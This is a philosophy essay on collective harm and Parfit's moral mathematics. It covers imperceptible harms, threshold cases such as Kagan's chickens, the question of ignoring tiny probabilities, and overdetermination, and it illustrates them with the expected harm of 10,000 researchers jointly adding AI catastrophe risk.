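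One reader objected that what matters is whether a pain is noticeably worse, and that "noticeably worse" could itself be vague. Chappell asked him to imagine someone so bad at comparing his own experiences that even a large increase in pain might not change what he reports. That person would still be suffering more. The reader called this a good point, but suggested that a person might feel more pain without minding it more. But minding is also a matter of degree, and Parfit thinks people can be wrong about how much they mind.

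The reader's better example was about fairness. Suppose two people with equal claims divide millions of gallons of water, and one gets an extra drop. It is hard to believe that this makes the division even slightly unfair. If fairness requires only rough equality, the boundary of rough equality is vague, and no single drop makes the division unfair. Chappell conceded that this kind of case was more compelling, though he still thought fairness might come in degrees. His answer seems right for pain, because the victims care about how much they hurt, whatever anyone calls it.

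### The torturer's nephew

If a single button press does harm, it should do harm even when nobody else is pressing. Parfit's case of the Single Torturer tests this. One morning only one torturer comes to work, but the victims are already, through natural causes, in about as much pain as five hundred presses would have caused. Knowing this, he presses his button once. Parfit was inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly. But many people disagreed, and in 1984 their disagreement persuaded him that it was safer to condemn the torturers for what they do together.

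By 1988 he had changed his mind and replaced the lone professional with a torturer's innocent nephew, visiting from the country. The torturers are on holiday, and the uncle offers his nephew a turn on the machine. The machines are already half-primed, as they would be on a working day after half the torturers had pressed. The uncle tells him not to worry, because lightning caused a short circuit and nobody else is involved.

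Parfit thinks the objection to pressing the button is the same whether or not the uncle is lying. The nephew is acting alone if lightning primed the machines and adding to other torturers' work if they did, but the victims feel the same either way. Similarly, Parfit says of the desert case that a person with a pint to give has the same reason to pour it into the cart whether the water already there came from other people or from a rain gutter.

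This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that a press does harm only because other people are pressing too. It won't persuade someone who thinks that one press does nothing whether or not others press. It also doesn't rule out that joining a group of torturers might be an additional wrong, which the nephew avoids if the uncle is telling the truth. But it shows that other people's contributions don't make a person's own effect any smaller.

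### From pain to risk

In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but thinks he defends this badly. She identifies three defences he gives: people can be mistaken about their pain, we can appeal to the total effect of what someone does, and accepting imperceptible harms gives a simple explanation of why the torturers act wrongly.

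She objects to the appeal to mistakes because, if people can be wrong about their own pain, it is unclear what "at least as bad as" compares. Chappell's distinction suggests that it compares the experiences, not the person's judgements about them.

Shrader-Frechette's doubts about total effects are more practical. Outside a thought experiment, perhaps nobody knows what all the other contributors did, and anyone who wants to avoid responsibility can say that the others did nothing. She gives the example of the roughly 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors blamed the tests for injuries and deaths, but she writes that courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants struggled to prove that all the exposures needed to cause the damage had taken place.

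She argues that Parfit achieves simplicity by leaving out most of what makes real cases difficult. In his story everyone knows the causes, pain is the only harm, and an act either does harm or doesn't. She would treat an increase in risk as a harm in itself. Engineers of the time estimated that a radiation dose of one rad causes about 0.0002 cancers per person. If 5,000 people receive one rad each, the expected number of cancers is 5,000 × 0.0002 = 1, even though none of them feels anything.

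A risk of cancer adds to the expected harm of exposing people to radiation, so it is a reason against exposing them. A person deciding what to do therefore doesn't need to settle the debatable question of whether a risk that never leads to illness has harmed anyone.

Risk is also what matters in the running case. Suppose that each of the 10,000 researchers adds the same amount to the 10% chance of catastrophe. Each then raises every person's risk of death or permanent displacement by

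0.10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

If one researcher stayed away, each person's risk would be 9.999% instead of 10%. Across 8 billion people, that difference of 0.001 percentage points adds up to the same 80,000 expected victims. As with the nephew, it would not matter whether the remaining 9.999% came from an asteroid or from her colleagues.

Nobody could detect a rise in the risk of catastrophe from 9.999% to 10%, just as no victim could detect the pain that one Harmless Torturer adds. The torturer can argue that a pain too slight to notice isn't a pain, but the researcher can't use that defence. She adds a small probability of a large harm, and if the catastrophe happens, each person who dies loses a whole life. Parfit thought it plausible, though mistaken, to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but he didn't think it plausible to say that a very small chance is no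 chance.

According to another of Chappell's posts, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky's survey of the subject draws a related distinction between cases where a person has an extremely small chance of making a difference, such as voting, and cases where a person could at most make a very tiny difference. The running case involves a tiny chance of making an enormous difference. Her doubts about such chances concern whether people estimate them correctly, not whether anyone would notice the result.

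A contribution's causal role could also be vague. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, argues that there may be no fact about whether one contribution to a collective harm plays any causal role. This problem doesn't arise in the running case, which assumes that every researcher adds 1 in 100,000. The article proposes that even when people can't assume such a figure, they still have a reason not to make a harm more secure.

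### Adding up small risks

Someone could accept that each researcher adds 1 in 100,000 to everyone's risk and still refuse to multiply that by 8 billion people, because no individual bears the total. Each person faces only a very small added risk, and so has only a weak complaint against the researcher. Perhaps no number of weak complaints should outweigh one strong complaint, such as the researcher's at having to give up her career.

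Chappell discusses a well-known example that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave in support of this way of thinking. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The staff can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that very many people are enjoying. It seems right to help him however many are watching, as if the viewers' pleasures could not be added together to outweigh his pain.

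Parfit's explanation is that Jones has a stronger claim to help because he is much worse off than the viewers, but a large enough audience would still outweigh his pain. Chappell accepts this and thinks any remaining discomfort arises because people can't really grasp very large numbers.

Parfit also argues that refusing to add small benefits can leave everyone worse off. He tests the claim that it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of people an extra minute each. A year is about half a million minutes. If a community of just over a million people faced this choice once for each member, always choosing the year would give everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes would give everyone about a million minutes, or two years. Chappell argues that the minutes are also better when the choice arises only once, because an ordinary minute of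 life is worth the same however many other minutes people receive.

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, finds a similar difficulty with risks. Many people think it is wrong to cure any number of headaches instead of saving a life. They also think it is fine to cure someone's headache with a treatment that carries a tiny risk of death. Dougherty argues that these beliefs are inconsistent, because taking the tiny risk often enough makes a death likely. If a pill has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the person who takes it, curing a million headaches with it will kill one person on average.

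The researchers are in a similar position. If each of them may ignore an added risk of 1 in 100,000 because it is small, then all 10,000 may do so, and everyone alive faces a 10% chance of catastrophe. Parfit describes fishermen who reason the same way. Each overfishes because the effect on any other fisherman is trivial, and none believes he is doing anything wrong, but after a few seasons they can't feed their children.

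Interrupting the match would deprive each viewer of at most a little enjoyment, but a person exposed to even a small risk of death could lose everything. Suppose that a factory's pollution gave each of 8 billion people an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. It would almost certainly kill between 79,000 and 81,000 people, and each of them would have at least as serious a complaint as Jones. So even someone who refuses to add up minor harms such as headaches should object to the factory.

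The AI researcher's case is less straightforward because everyone shares the same fate. Her contribution will most likely change nothing, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing about a catastrophe for everyone. The expected number of victims is about 80,000, the same as for the factory. Someone who cares only about how many people will probably die might still worry more about the factory, since the researcher will probably kill nobody. But the fact that nobody would escape the catastrophe is a strange reason to consider her risk less serious.

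Anyone who adds up the risks in this way must add up the benefits too. If the researcher's work also reduced each person's risk of dying from disease by 2 in 100,000, no patient could notice that benefit either, but it would save 160,000 lives in expectation, twice the number of deaths the work would be expected to cause.

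## Small chances of tipping the outcome

A researcher who adds 1 in 100,000 to everyone's risk certainly makes a slight difference. If the danger arises only when the number of researchers reaches a threshold, she will probably make no difference, because the total will probably be well above or below it. But there is a small chance that the total lands exactly on the threshold, and then the whole danger depends on her. Kagan argues that this small chance is enough to make contributing wrong. He thinks many, perhaps most, real cases of collective harm work this way.

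### Kagan's chickens

Suppose a chicken on a factory farm suffers more than anyone gains by eating it. A customer who buys one at the supermarket still seems to do no harm, because the chicken is already dead and the butcher won't notice one sale more or less. Kagan replies that the butcher must keep some track of his sales, or he wouldn't know how many chickens to order. Imagine that they come in crates of 25 and that he orders another crate each time he has sold 25. The argument then has four steps:

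1. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 prompts a new order.
2. The customer doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold since his last order, so her purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of prompting the next one.
3. If it does, the farm raises and kills 25 more chickens.
4. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

The size of the crate cancels out. With crates of 144, she would have a 1 in 144 chance of causing 144 chickens to suffer, which is again one chicken in expectation. She doesn't need to know the crate size, provided the butcher orders about as many chickens as he sells. He has good reason to, since otherwise he would run short or be left with more and more unsold meat.

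Suppose that n people contribute, that one contribution triggers a total harm B, and that the contributors share a total benefit g equally. Each act then has an expected harm of B/n and a benefit of g/n. So if the total harm is greater than the total benefit, each act's expected harm is also greater than its benefit.

Kagan later corrects the first step. If the 25th customer had walked past the counter, the next customer would have bought the 25th chicken instead. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of the 67 customers had stayed at home. If he sells exactly 150, he orders six crates, and any one of the 150 customers could have reduced the order to five by staying at home. So on any given day either every customer makes a difference or none does, and there is no single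 guilty customer. The chance that the day's total is a multiple of 25 is 1 in 25, so the expected harm is still one chicken.

### What the researcher knows

Suppose the danger in the running case appears once enough researchers have joined, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. All 10,000 take part. If the number needed is 9,999 or lower, the danger exists with or without any particular researcher. She is pivotal only if it is exactly 10,000, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Her expected harm is

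1/10,000 × 800,000,000 = 80,000 victims.

That is both an equal share of the total and the harm she would do if each researcher added the same amount of risk. But whether these amounts match depends on what she knows, as the table shows.

| What the researcher knows | Chance that she is pivotal | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is anywhere from 1 to 10,000, and everyone else takes part | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 |
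| The threshold is anywhere from 9,001 to 10,000, and everyone else takes part | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 |
| The threshold is 6,000, and everyone else takes part | 0 | 0 |
| The threshold is 6,000, and anywhere from 5,000 to 6,999 others take part | 1 in 2,000 | 400,000 |

(Within each range every number is equally likely, and nobody replaces a researcher who stays away.)

In the third row, she would be pivotal only if exactly 4,000 of her colleagues dropped out. Even if she gave that a one-in-a-billion chance, her expected harm would be 0.8 victims. The fourth row has the same threshold, but the result is very different because she doesn't know how many others will join. Knowing the threshold excuses her only if she also knows that the total will be far from it.

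Kagan accepts that the expected harm of a contribution can be zero. He imagines that the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phone him and prove that the butcher orders chickens in multiples of 25 and that other customers will buy exactly 66 today. His own purchase would be the 67th and would harm no chickens, so a consequentialist can't object to it unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. This is easy enough to accept for one customer with unusual information, but harder if all 10,000 researchers get the equivalent phone call. Each then calculates correctly that she does no harm, yet together they create 800 million expected victims. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* calls this an "each/we dilemma", and Kagan's argument doesn't resolve it.

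### Budolfson's buffers

According to Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, people are very often in the position of the customer who got the call. His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

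The 18,001st sale would therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer should assume a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering them, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is one extra shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record has no reason to think this month's total will be 18,001, so the chance is far below 1 in 5,000 and the expected effect is close to zero.

Budolfson concludes that a threshold doesn't by itself give each of n contributors a 1 in n chance of being pivotal. The chance depends mostly on how far the total is likely to be from the threshold, just as a voter's chance of deciding an election falls sharply when one candidate has a reliable lead. He thinks consumers usually know enough about supply chains to expect a buffer at each stage, and that these buffers needn't be large if they are reliable. For example, shops sell out-of-date meat to dog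 food plants, and ranchers choose the size of their herds largely by how much grazing land and feed they can get.

Budolfson himself points out an odd consequence. If waste makes a purchase harmless, factory farmers could make their customers innocent by raising and wasting more animals. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could make its staff innocent by hiring 2,000 more researchers than the dangerous work needed. No researcher could then prevent anything by leaving, but few people would think that overstaffing had made the work more innocent.

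Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree that the 1 in n rule fails in general, but deny that people who buy chicken are in the position of Richard's customers. Their first argument starts from market data. According to one estimate, if Americans ate a million more chickens, farms would raise only about 760,000 more, because the extra demand would raise the price and put off some other buyers. The effect of a million purchases is the sum of the effects of the first, the second and so on, so the average effect is 0.76 of a chicken. A single purchase could have an expected effect near zero only if it were very different from most of the others. But a million extra purchases in a week, spread across the country, come to fewer than three per supermarket, and it is hard to see why the later ones should matter so much more than the first.

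Their second argument allows that production may move in large, widely spaced jumps. The customer doesn't know how close total consumption is to the next jump, so her expected effect is an average over the possibilities. If her best guess for the year is 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million, Isaacs and colleagues calculate that her purchase has an expected effect of at least 0.68 of a chicken. The argument doesn't apply to Richard's customers, because their uncertainty about his sales is small compared with the distance to his threshold.

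Buffers matter less than they seem to. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell still orders more when its sales rise and fewer when they fall. If most signals from the shops got lost on the way to the farm, the expected effect of a million purchases would shrink in the same proportion as the expected effect of one. A million purchases do have a large effect, so more than a tiny share of the signals must reach the farm. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell adds that buffers can keep a customer's choice from affecting production only while other people's behaviour is predictable. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should suspect that many others may be about to do the same.

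Budolfson is right that deriving an expected harm of one unit from a threshold requires evidence about the particular case. For chickens, the evidence seems to support a figure not far below Kagan's. AI has nothing like the market data. Nobody has observed how the probability of a catastrophe changes when the field grows by a tenth, so the first argument of Isaacs and colleagues must rest on an assumption. Suppose a field of 10,000 researchers carries a 10% risk and a field of 9,000 would carry a 9% risk. The last thousand researchers then account for 80 million expected victims, or 80,000 each on average, and any one of them would need a special reason to think that she accounts for much less. Their second argument applies more directly, because an AI researcher lacks the years of sales figures and the known threshold that Richard's customers have.

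### Whether there is always a trigger

Nefsky objects to an earlier step in the argument, Kagan's claim that if enough contributions cause a harm, at least one of them must make a difference. She thinks that in some cases none does. Some of these cases involve vague boundaries, like the one between mild and severe pain. In another, someone raises a voltage one nanovolt at a time while a meter registers only whole kilovolts. Once the voltage is close to a kilovolt, vibration or some other disturbance could make the reading jump from 0 to 1 at any moment. Nefsky argues that the reading jumps because many increases have brought the voltage near enough, and that it is a mistake to credit the last nanovolt.

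In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, Chappell accepts that the last nanovolt may have been unnecessary. But he argues that if we hold fixed whatever disturbance occurred at that moment, there was some lowest voltage at which the reading would have jumped, and one nanovolt less would have left it at 0. So one of the increases made the difference, though it may have been an earlier one, and we may never know which.

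In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) thinks Nefsky found serious gaps in Kagan's argument but didn't show that its conclusion is false. He argues that the leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, although people may be unable to perceive it. Isaacs and colleagues argue that an expected effect can be vague and still be definitely well above zero.

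In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell lists the mistakes that he thinks lead people to believe in collective harms to which no individual makes a difference:

- They round a tiny chance of a huge effect down to zero.
- They claim that a system responds to large changes but not to small ones, although enough small changes make a large one.
- They generalise from the first contribution in a series, which may not be typical of the rest.
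- They mistake vagueness in a word for vagueness in what it describes, as with the "healthy" fish population.
- They infer from the role of luck in fixing a threshold that there isn't one.

Chappell finds the last mistake on the list in the kilovolt example. The first two are common in everyday excuses, such as the claim that one customer won't affect the poultry industry. None of the five mistakes occurs in Budolfson's T-shirt case, because he grants that Richard has a precise tipping point and he has a reason for thinking that sales won't reach it.

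The dispute about triggers matters less for the running case than for pain. The boundary between 8 billion people being alive and being dead is not vague. It may be vague at what point AI has permanently displaced humanity rather than left it some say in its future, but people can lose their say by degrees, and a researcher's work could still leave them with slightly less.

### Disregarding very small probabilities

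Someone could accept that she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing about a catastrophe and reply that nobody should have to think about chances that small. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, considers this reply in connection with voting. He calculates that a utilitarian has reason to vote if the better candidate's victory would on average bring Americans a benefit more than half as great as the cost of voting. (The numbers work out this way if, for example, the voter has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding the result for 200 million people.)

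Parfit answers with the example of a nuclear engineer, who can perhaps ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, but not the same risk of killing a million people. The chance is equally small in both cases, so its smallness can't be what makes the first risk negligible. The difference is in the expected harm, which is a millionth of a death in the first case and one death in the second, compared with 80,000 deaths in the researcher's case.

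As with the headache pill, small chances add up when people take them often. Suppose a reactor has a thousand components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a disaster. A country with a hundred such reactors would have a disaster about every ten days.

The case for ignoring small chances is stronger when the numbers are more extreme. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the same forum as Sempere's, mentions a probability of 10^-20 of gaining 10^40 units of value. In expectation this is worth as much as a certain 10^20 units, but treating the two as equivalent seems crazy. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes how ignoring small chances can also help theories that absolutely forbid certain acts. Such theories have trouble guiding anyone under uncertainty, since almost any act has some chance of being a forbidden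 one, but they become usable if people may ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty.

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, a danger most people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet proposed a cut-off of 1 in 144,768. The researcher's 1 in 100,000 falls between the two, so she could ignore it under Buffon's rule but not under Condorcet's. If the field grew to 15,000 people and the total risk of catastrophe stayed at 10%, each researcher would add 1 in 150,000. All of them could then ignore their contributions under either rule, even though everyone alive would still face the 10% risk.

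Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, uses a similar problem to argue against people who think their own chance of preventing human extinction is too small to count. A forum *Summary* of her paper describes an asteroid heading for Earth and many defences, each of which costs little and is very unlikely to work. Someone who ignores low probabilities won't launch any of them, even if launching many would almost certainly save everyone. For example, if each of 100,000 missiles had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, firing them all would succeed more than 99% of the time, but someone following Buffon's rule wouldn't fire any.

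Kosonen suggests that people should consider whether the group, rather than each individual, has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. A reader of the summary objected that a utilitarian compares the options actually open to her, and what everybody does together isn't one of them. That seems right, but it doesn't justify ignoring chances below a cut-off. We can give each missile's 1 in 20,000 chance its full weight without appealing to the group, which also avoids having to decide which group to count. Kosonen estimates, on assumptions she considers conservative, that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, and even that joint effect is below Buffon's cut-off.

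Another problem with cut-offs is that any risk can be made to look small by describing it in enough detail. The chance that an asteroid wipes us out on 4 January 2055 is negligible, and so is the chance for every other date. Kosonen therefore prefers a version that ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, up to some small total probability. But as she explains in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, someone who follows this version can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. It wouldn't help the researcher anyway, because ignoring the worst one-in-ten-thousandth of the possibilities leaves nearly all of a 10% chance of catastrophe in place, along with the difference between 10% and 9.999%.

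### Pricing a career in microdooms

In 2023, one author tried to estimate how many microdooms a person averts over a career in AI safety, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The author used three models and described them as extremely naive.

| Model | Inputs | Microdooms averted by one career |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | An ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and each extra person adds less than the one before | 49 |
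| Unequal contributions | 350 people are already cutting the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |
| Straight line | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points | 10 |

One estimate is that an additional safety professional averts at least one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of doom. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The most effective global health charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life, and at that rate, averting a microdoom is worth $40 million.

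The models' results come mostly from their assumptions. Each model starts with a guess about how much a whole workforce reduces the risk, then assigns part of that reduction to one person. The 286 microdooms in the second model is 10% divided by 350, which is the average per person and not an estimate of what a 351st person would add. The first model's figure is for an extra person, but it depends heavily on how many there are already. On the same curve, someone joining a workforce of 10,000 would avert fewer than two microdooms instead of 49. Readers also pointed out that global health charities can check such estimates against results, while people working on AI safety mostly can't.

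The same arithmetic gives the cost of offsetting a career that adds risk. If risk rises in proportion to the number of researchers, each of the 10,000 in the running case adds 0.10 ÷ 10,000, or 10 microdooms, which is 80,000 expected victims. Saving that many lives at $5,000 each would cost $400 million. A researcher who gave $100,000 to effective charities every year for 40 years would save about 800 people, 1% of the number needed to offset the risk she added.

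With diminishing returns, the early researchers do most of the damage. If the risk rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, from nothing with one to 10% with 10,000, the first hundred create half of it. The last to join adds about 1.1 microdooms, or 8,700 expected victims. If contributions are unequal instead, so that a tenth of the researchers create 90% of the risk, each of those thousand people accounts for an average of 720,000 expected victims and each of the others for about 8,900. (This drops the assumption that the researchers are all equally placed.) Even the lowest of these figures is in the thousands, but a researcher who accepts any of them has to accept several assumptions too:

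- The joint work really does create a 10% risk. If the true figure is 0.1%, every result is a hundred times smaller.
- The risk responds to one more researcher in something like the way the chosen curve implies. If she knows that the field is far past a threshold, she adds almost nothing, whatever the average may be.
- Her work doesn't also reduce the risk. If it adds 10 microdooms and averts 12, she saves 16,000 lives in expectation.
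- Her joining makes the field larger by one. If the laboratory would otherwise have hired someone just like her, there are 10,000 researchers either way, and none of the three curves gives her any effect at all.

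## Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Suppose a researcher knows for certain that the catastrophe doesn't depend on her. Perhaps more people work in the field than it would take to cause the catastrophe, or an equally good applicant would replace her if she left. Her expected harm is then zero, even if she counts small chances and small effects. Parfit at first thought that people in this position could still be acting wrongly because of what they do together, but he later changed his mind.

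### The two shooters

In Parfit's example, X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man therefore left him worse off than he would otherwise have been, so by the rule that Parfit drew from the Rescue Missions, neither harmed him. Anyone who thinks that only the effects of the single act matter must conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit found this absurd. In 1984 he held that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

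Parfit then needed a way to decide who belongs to the group. He would have survived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had no part in the shooting. He therefore counted only the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. X alone would not have prevented the death, because Y would still have fired. X and Y together would have, so the group doesn't include Astaire.

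This principle excuses some people who kill. Chappell describes Sam, who is about to kill a man and is certain to succeed. Jane can save another innocent person only by killing the same man first, so she kills him. If she did so only because Sam was about to, the smallest group is Sam alone, because the man would have lived if Sam had posed no threat. Sam then acts wrongly and Jane doesn't, although Jane killed the man. But if Jane would have killed him whatever Sam did, the smallest group is Sam and Jane, and both act wrongly.

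In both versions, Jane's act kills the man a few moments early and saves someone else. We can reasonably think worse of the Jane who would have killed regardless, but it is harder to believe that she should have let the other person die because of what she would have done in circumstances that never arose. The condition seems better suited to judging Jane than to deciding what she should do. It also doesn't excuse the researchers as a group. Someone who joins a field that is already dangerous can compare herself to the innocent Jane, but if all 10,000 joined only because the others had, they can't blame someone outside the group, as Jane can blame Sam.

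The principle has another difficulty when a group has more members than it needs. Suppose it takes 9,000 researchers to create the danger and all 10,000 take part. There would have been no danger if 1,001 of them had stayed away, but any 1,001 would do, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed the same problem with five people standing on a platform that needs only four to raise the miners' lift. Any two of the five could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups, and he said that his principle needed some further claim to cover such cases. One natural addition is to count everyone who belongs to at least one of the smallest groups. That includes all 10,000 researchers and still excludes people who played no part, such as Fred Astaire.

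### Why it would be wrong to belong to the group

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, raises a more basic problem. Parfit tests whether X's shot harms the victim by imagining the closest world without that shot, where Y still fires and kills the victim. Petersson applies the same test to the pair of shots. The closest world in which X and Y don't both shoot is arguably one in which just one of them does, and the victim still dies. If so, by this test the pair of shots doesn't harm the victim either. Parfit gets a different result because he assumes that without the pair, neither man would have fired, which Petersson considers arbitrary at best.

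A defender of the smallest-group idea can reply that both men could have held their fire, and that this is the relevant comparison for judging what they did together. The idea remains popular among philosophers who think that to harm someone is to make them worse off, and *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) names Neil Feit as a more recent defender. But the reply introduces a special comparison for groups without explaining why belonging to such a group should make a person's own act wrong.

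Petersson's explanation is that each shot tended to cause the death. He means that each particular bullet had started a process that would have killed the victim if the other bullet hadn't, not that shots usually kill. On this account, an act is wrong because of the feature that makes it a member of the group, and membership itself adds nothing to its wrongness.

Petersson uses the example of the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland, which may well have been overdetermined. If it was, the cod would have vanished just as fast without any one fisherman. The fishermen need not have belonged to the same union or even known each other. All they had in common was a causal connection to the collapse, so if a man's fishing was wrong, that connection must be the reason. Petersson also imagines someone who eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, which kills him at the moment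 when the food poisoning would have. Neither made him die sooner, yet both seem bad for him, even though a haemorrhage cannot participate in a collective act.

This avoids guilt by association, but it means that something can count against an act that makes nobody worse off. A referee asked about a version in which X's fatal shot also saves someone else's life. Petersson replied that X then acts rightly, but that the shot's tendency to kill still counts against it, because X should have saved that life some other way if he could. Petersson argues only that people who condemn both shooters for Parfit's reasons are committed to something like this view, without insisting that it is correct.

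The view fits the running case less well than the shooting, because each bullet was enough to kill, while no researcher's work is enough to cause a catastrophe without the work of thousands of others. The researcher contributes only in the weaker way that one boat's catch contributes to the depletion of a fishery. Formal tests of causation can measure that weaker connection, but they can't show whether it matters morally when removing her contribution would change nothing.

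### The retraction

In the 1988 draft, Parfit traced his earlier mistake to an ambiguity in the word "wrong". An act is objectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given all the relevant facts, including those she doesn't know. It is subjectively wrong if she ought not to do it given what she has reason to believe. An act can be wrong in one sense but not the other, as he shows with another story about trapped miners. Ten men are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Given her evidence, the agent ought to close the third gate, which saves nine for certain instead of five on average, even though this is certain to be objectively wrong because closing one of the other gates would save all ten.

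Parfit later said that the two shooters together acted objectively wrongly, since together they could have spared the victim, but that neither acted objectively wrongly on his own, since neither could have spared the victim by himself. These claims are consistent, just as people who are individually weak can be strong together. In 1984, he had mistakenly inferred that each shooter acted wrongly from the fact that they acted wrongly together.

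Calling an act objectively wrong implies no blame, however. Parfit's example is Hitler's parents, who could not have known what would follow from having a child. Blame depends on what each person intended or had reason to believe, so the shooters' guilt depends on details that the original story left out:

- If they fired at the same moment by coincidence, each meant to kill and had every reason to think that his shot would make the difference. Parfit sees no injustice in punishing both as severely as successful murderers.
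- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. They acted wrongly at that earlier stage, when the death was not yet overdetermined.
- If they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, Parfit wants to know why they fired at all. They might have been following orders, as in a firing squad, or each might have wanted to spare the other from being the sole killer. Some motives of this kind deserve blame and others may not.

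This rests on Parfit's belief that if people deserve blame at all, how much they deserve can't depend on luck. He imagines running upstairs because he has left the baby in the bath. On the way, he may feel he doesn't yet know how badly he has acted, since that seems to depend on whether the baby has drowned. Parfit thinks we should try to correct this feeling, because the negligence is the same either way.

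*Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects the 1984 view but gives intentions a larger role. It argues that a person's intentions determine whether the act itself is wrong, as well as how liable the person is to be punished or to pay compensation.

On Parfit's later view, a researcher who had good reason to think her work would be decisive, and did it anyway, isn't excused if she later learns that the field had a thousand more people than it needed. Someone who had good evidence from the start that her work wasn't needed is in a better position. But such evidence is rarely conclusive, and Parfit thinks even a slight doubt can matter.

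### Flat valleys

Parfit compares outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. People who have together done worse than they could have are below the summit, and each can check what would happen if he alone changed course. If the outcome would be better, he is on a slope and should climb. If it would be worse, he is on a lower peak, as when setting off alone to attempt a better rescue would wreck the second-best one. If it would be no different, he is in a flat valley, like the two shooters.

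In a flat valley, abstaining can't make the outcome worse, and it will improve the outcome if enough others abstain too. Parfit therefore thinks each person ought to abstain if there is the slightest chance that enough others will. Suppose again that the danger needs 9,000 researchers and all 10,000 are taking part. If one of them could leave without making anyone worse off, she should, because exactly 1,000 others might also leave, in which case her departure would remove the danger.

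But leaving usually has some cost, and this changes the structure of the case. Suppose her salary would let her save four lives through charity. If too few others leave, her departure protects nobody and those four people die. She is then on a lower peak, as in a coordination problem that Donald Regan had described, and she has to weigh the chance of helping against the cost. Since removing the danger would save 800 million people in expectation, it is worth giving up four lives only if the chance that her departure is pivotal is greater than

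4 ÷ 800,000,000 = 1 in 200 million.

That is a low bar, but someone who knows that the field has thousands more people than the threshold requires may not meet it. Parfit says that many apparent flat valleys contain small losses of this kind. For example, if a candidate is certain to lose, each extra person who takes the trouble to vote for her makes things slightly worse.

### When a replacement is waiting

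In the case of the two shooters, both fire. In another of Parfit's cases, which is an example of pre-emption, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y shoots him dead before it takes effect. Parfit treats the two cases alike. The victim would have died soon even if only X or only Y had acted, and the few minutes of life that Y takes away matter less than the pain Y prevents.

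In practice, though, a researcher can more easily tell whether she has surplus colleagues than whether she has a replacement. Surplus colleagues are already at work, so she can count them, but a replacement would start only if she refused and may not have done anything yet.

In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) argues that this also affects the expected-harm reply. Kagan's customer has a chance of triggering an order for more chickens, and this chance may be enough to make her purchase wrong. Venkatesh compares her with George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, who must decide whether to take a job in chemical weapons research. Filling the job has a large effect, because it leads to more weapons. But if another chemist is certain to take the job and do equivalent work, George doesn't make it any more likely that someone will fill it. The expected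 difference he makes is therefore zero, even if every small effect and small chance counts in full.

Venkatesh allows that George may not be sure someone else would take the job. A small chance that nobody would makes the expected harm of accepting it positive. But the next chemist might pursue even more dangerous research, and that possibility could cancel out the first.

In markets, other people often replace part of what one person gives up. If a government caps emissions and lets firms trade permits, a household that burns less fuel leaves permits for someone else to use. If people are eventually going to burn all the available fossil fuel, someone else will burn whatever one person saves. Venkatesh thinks either effect is unlikely to cancel a person's cut completely, but expects that cutting one's emissions by a tonne reduces the total by less than a tonne. The philosopher John Broome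 estimated that a drive in a large car does about $1 of expected harm. If others made up half of whatever a driver saved, skipping the drive would prevent about 50 cents of expected harm.
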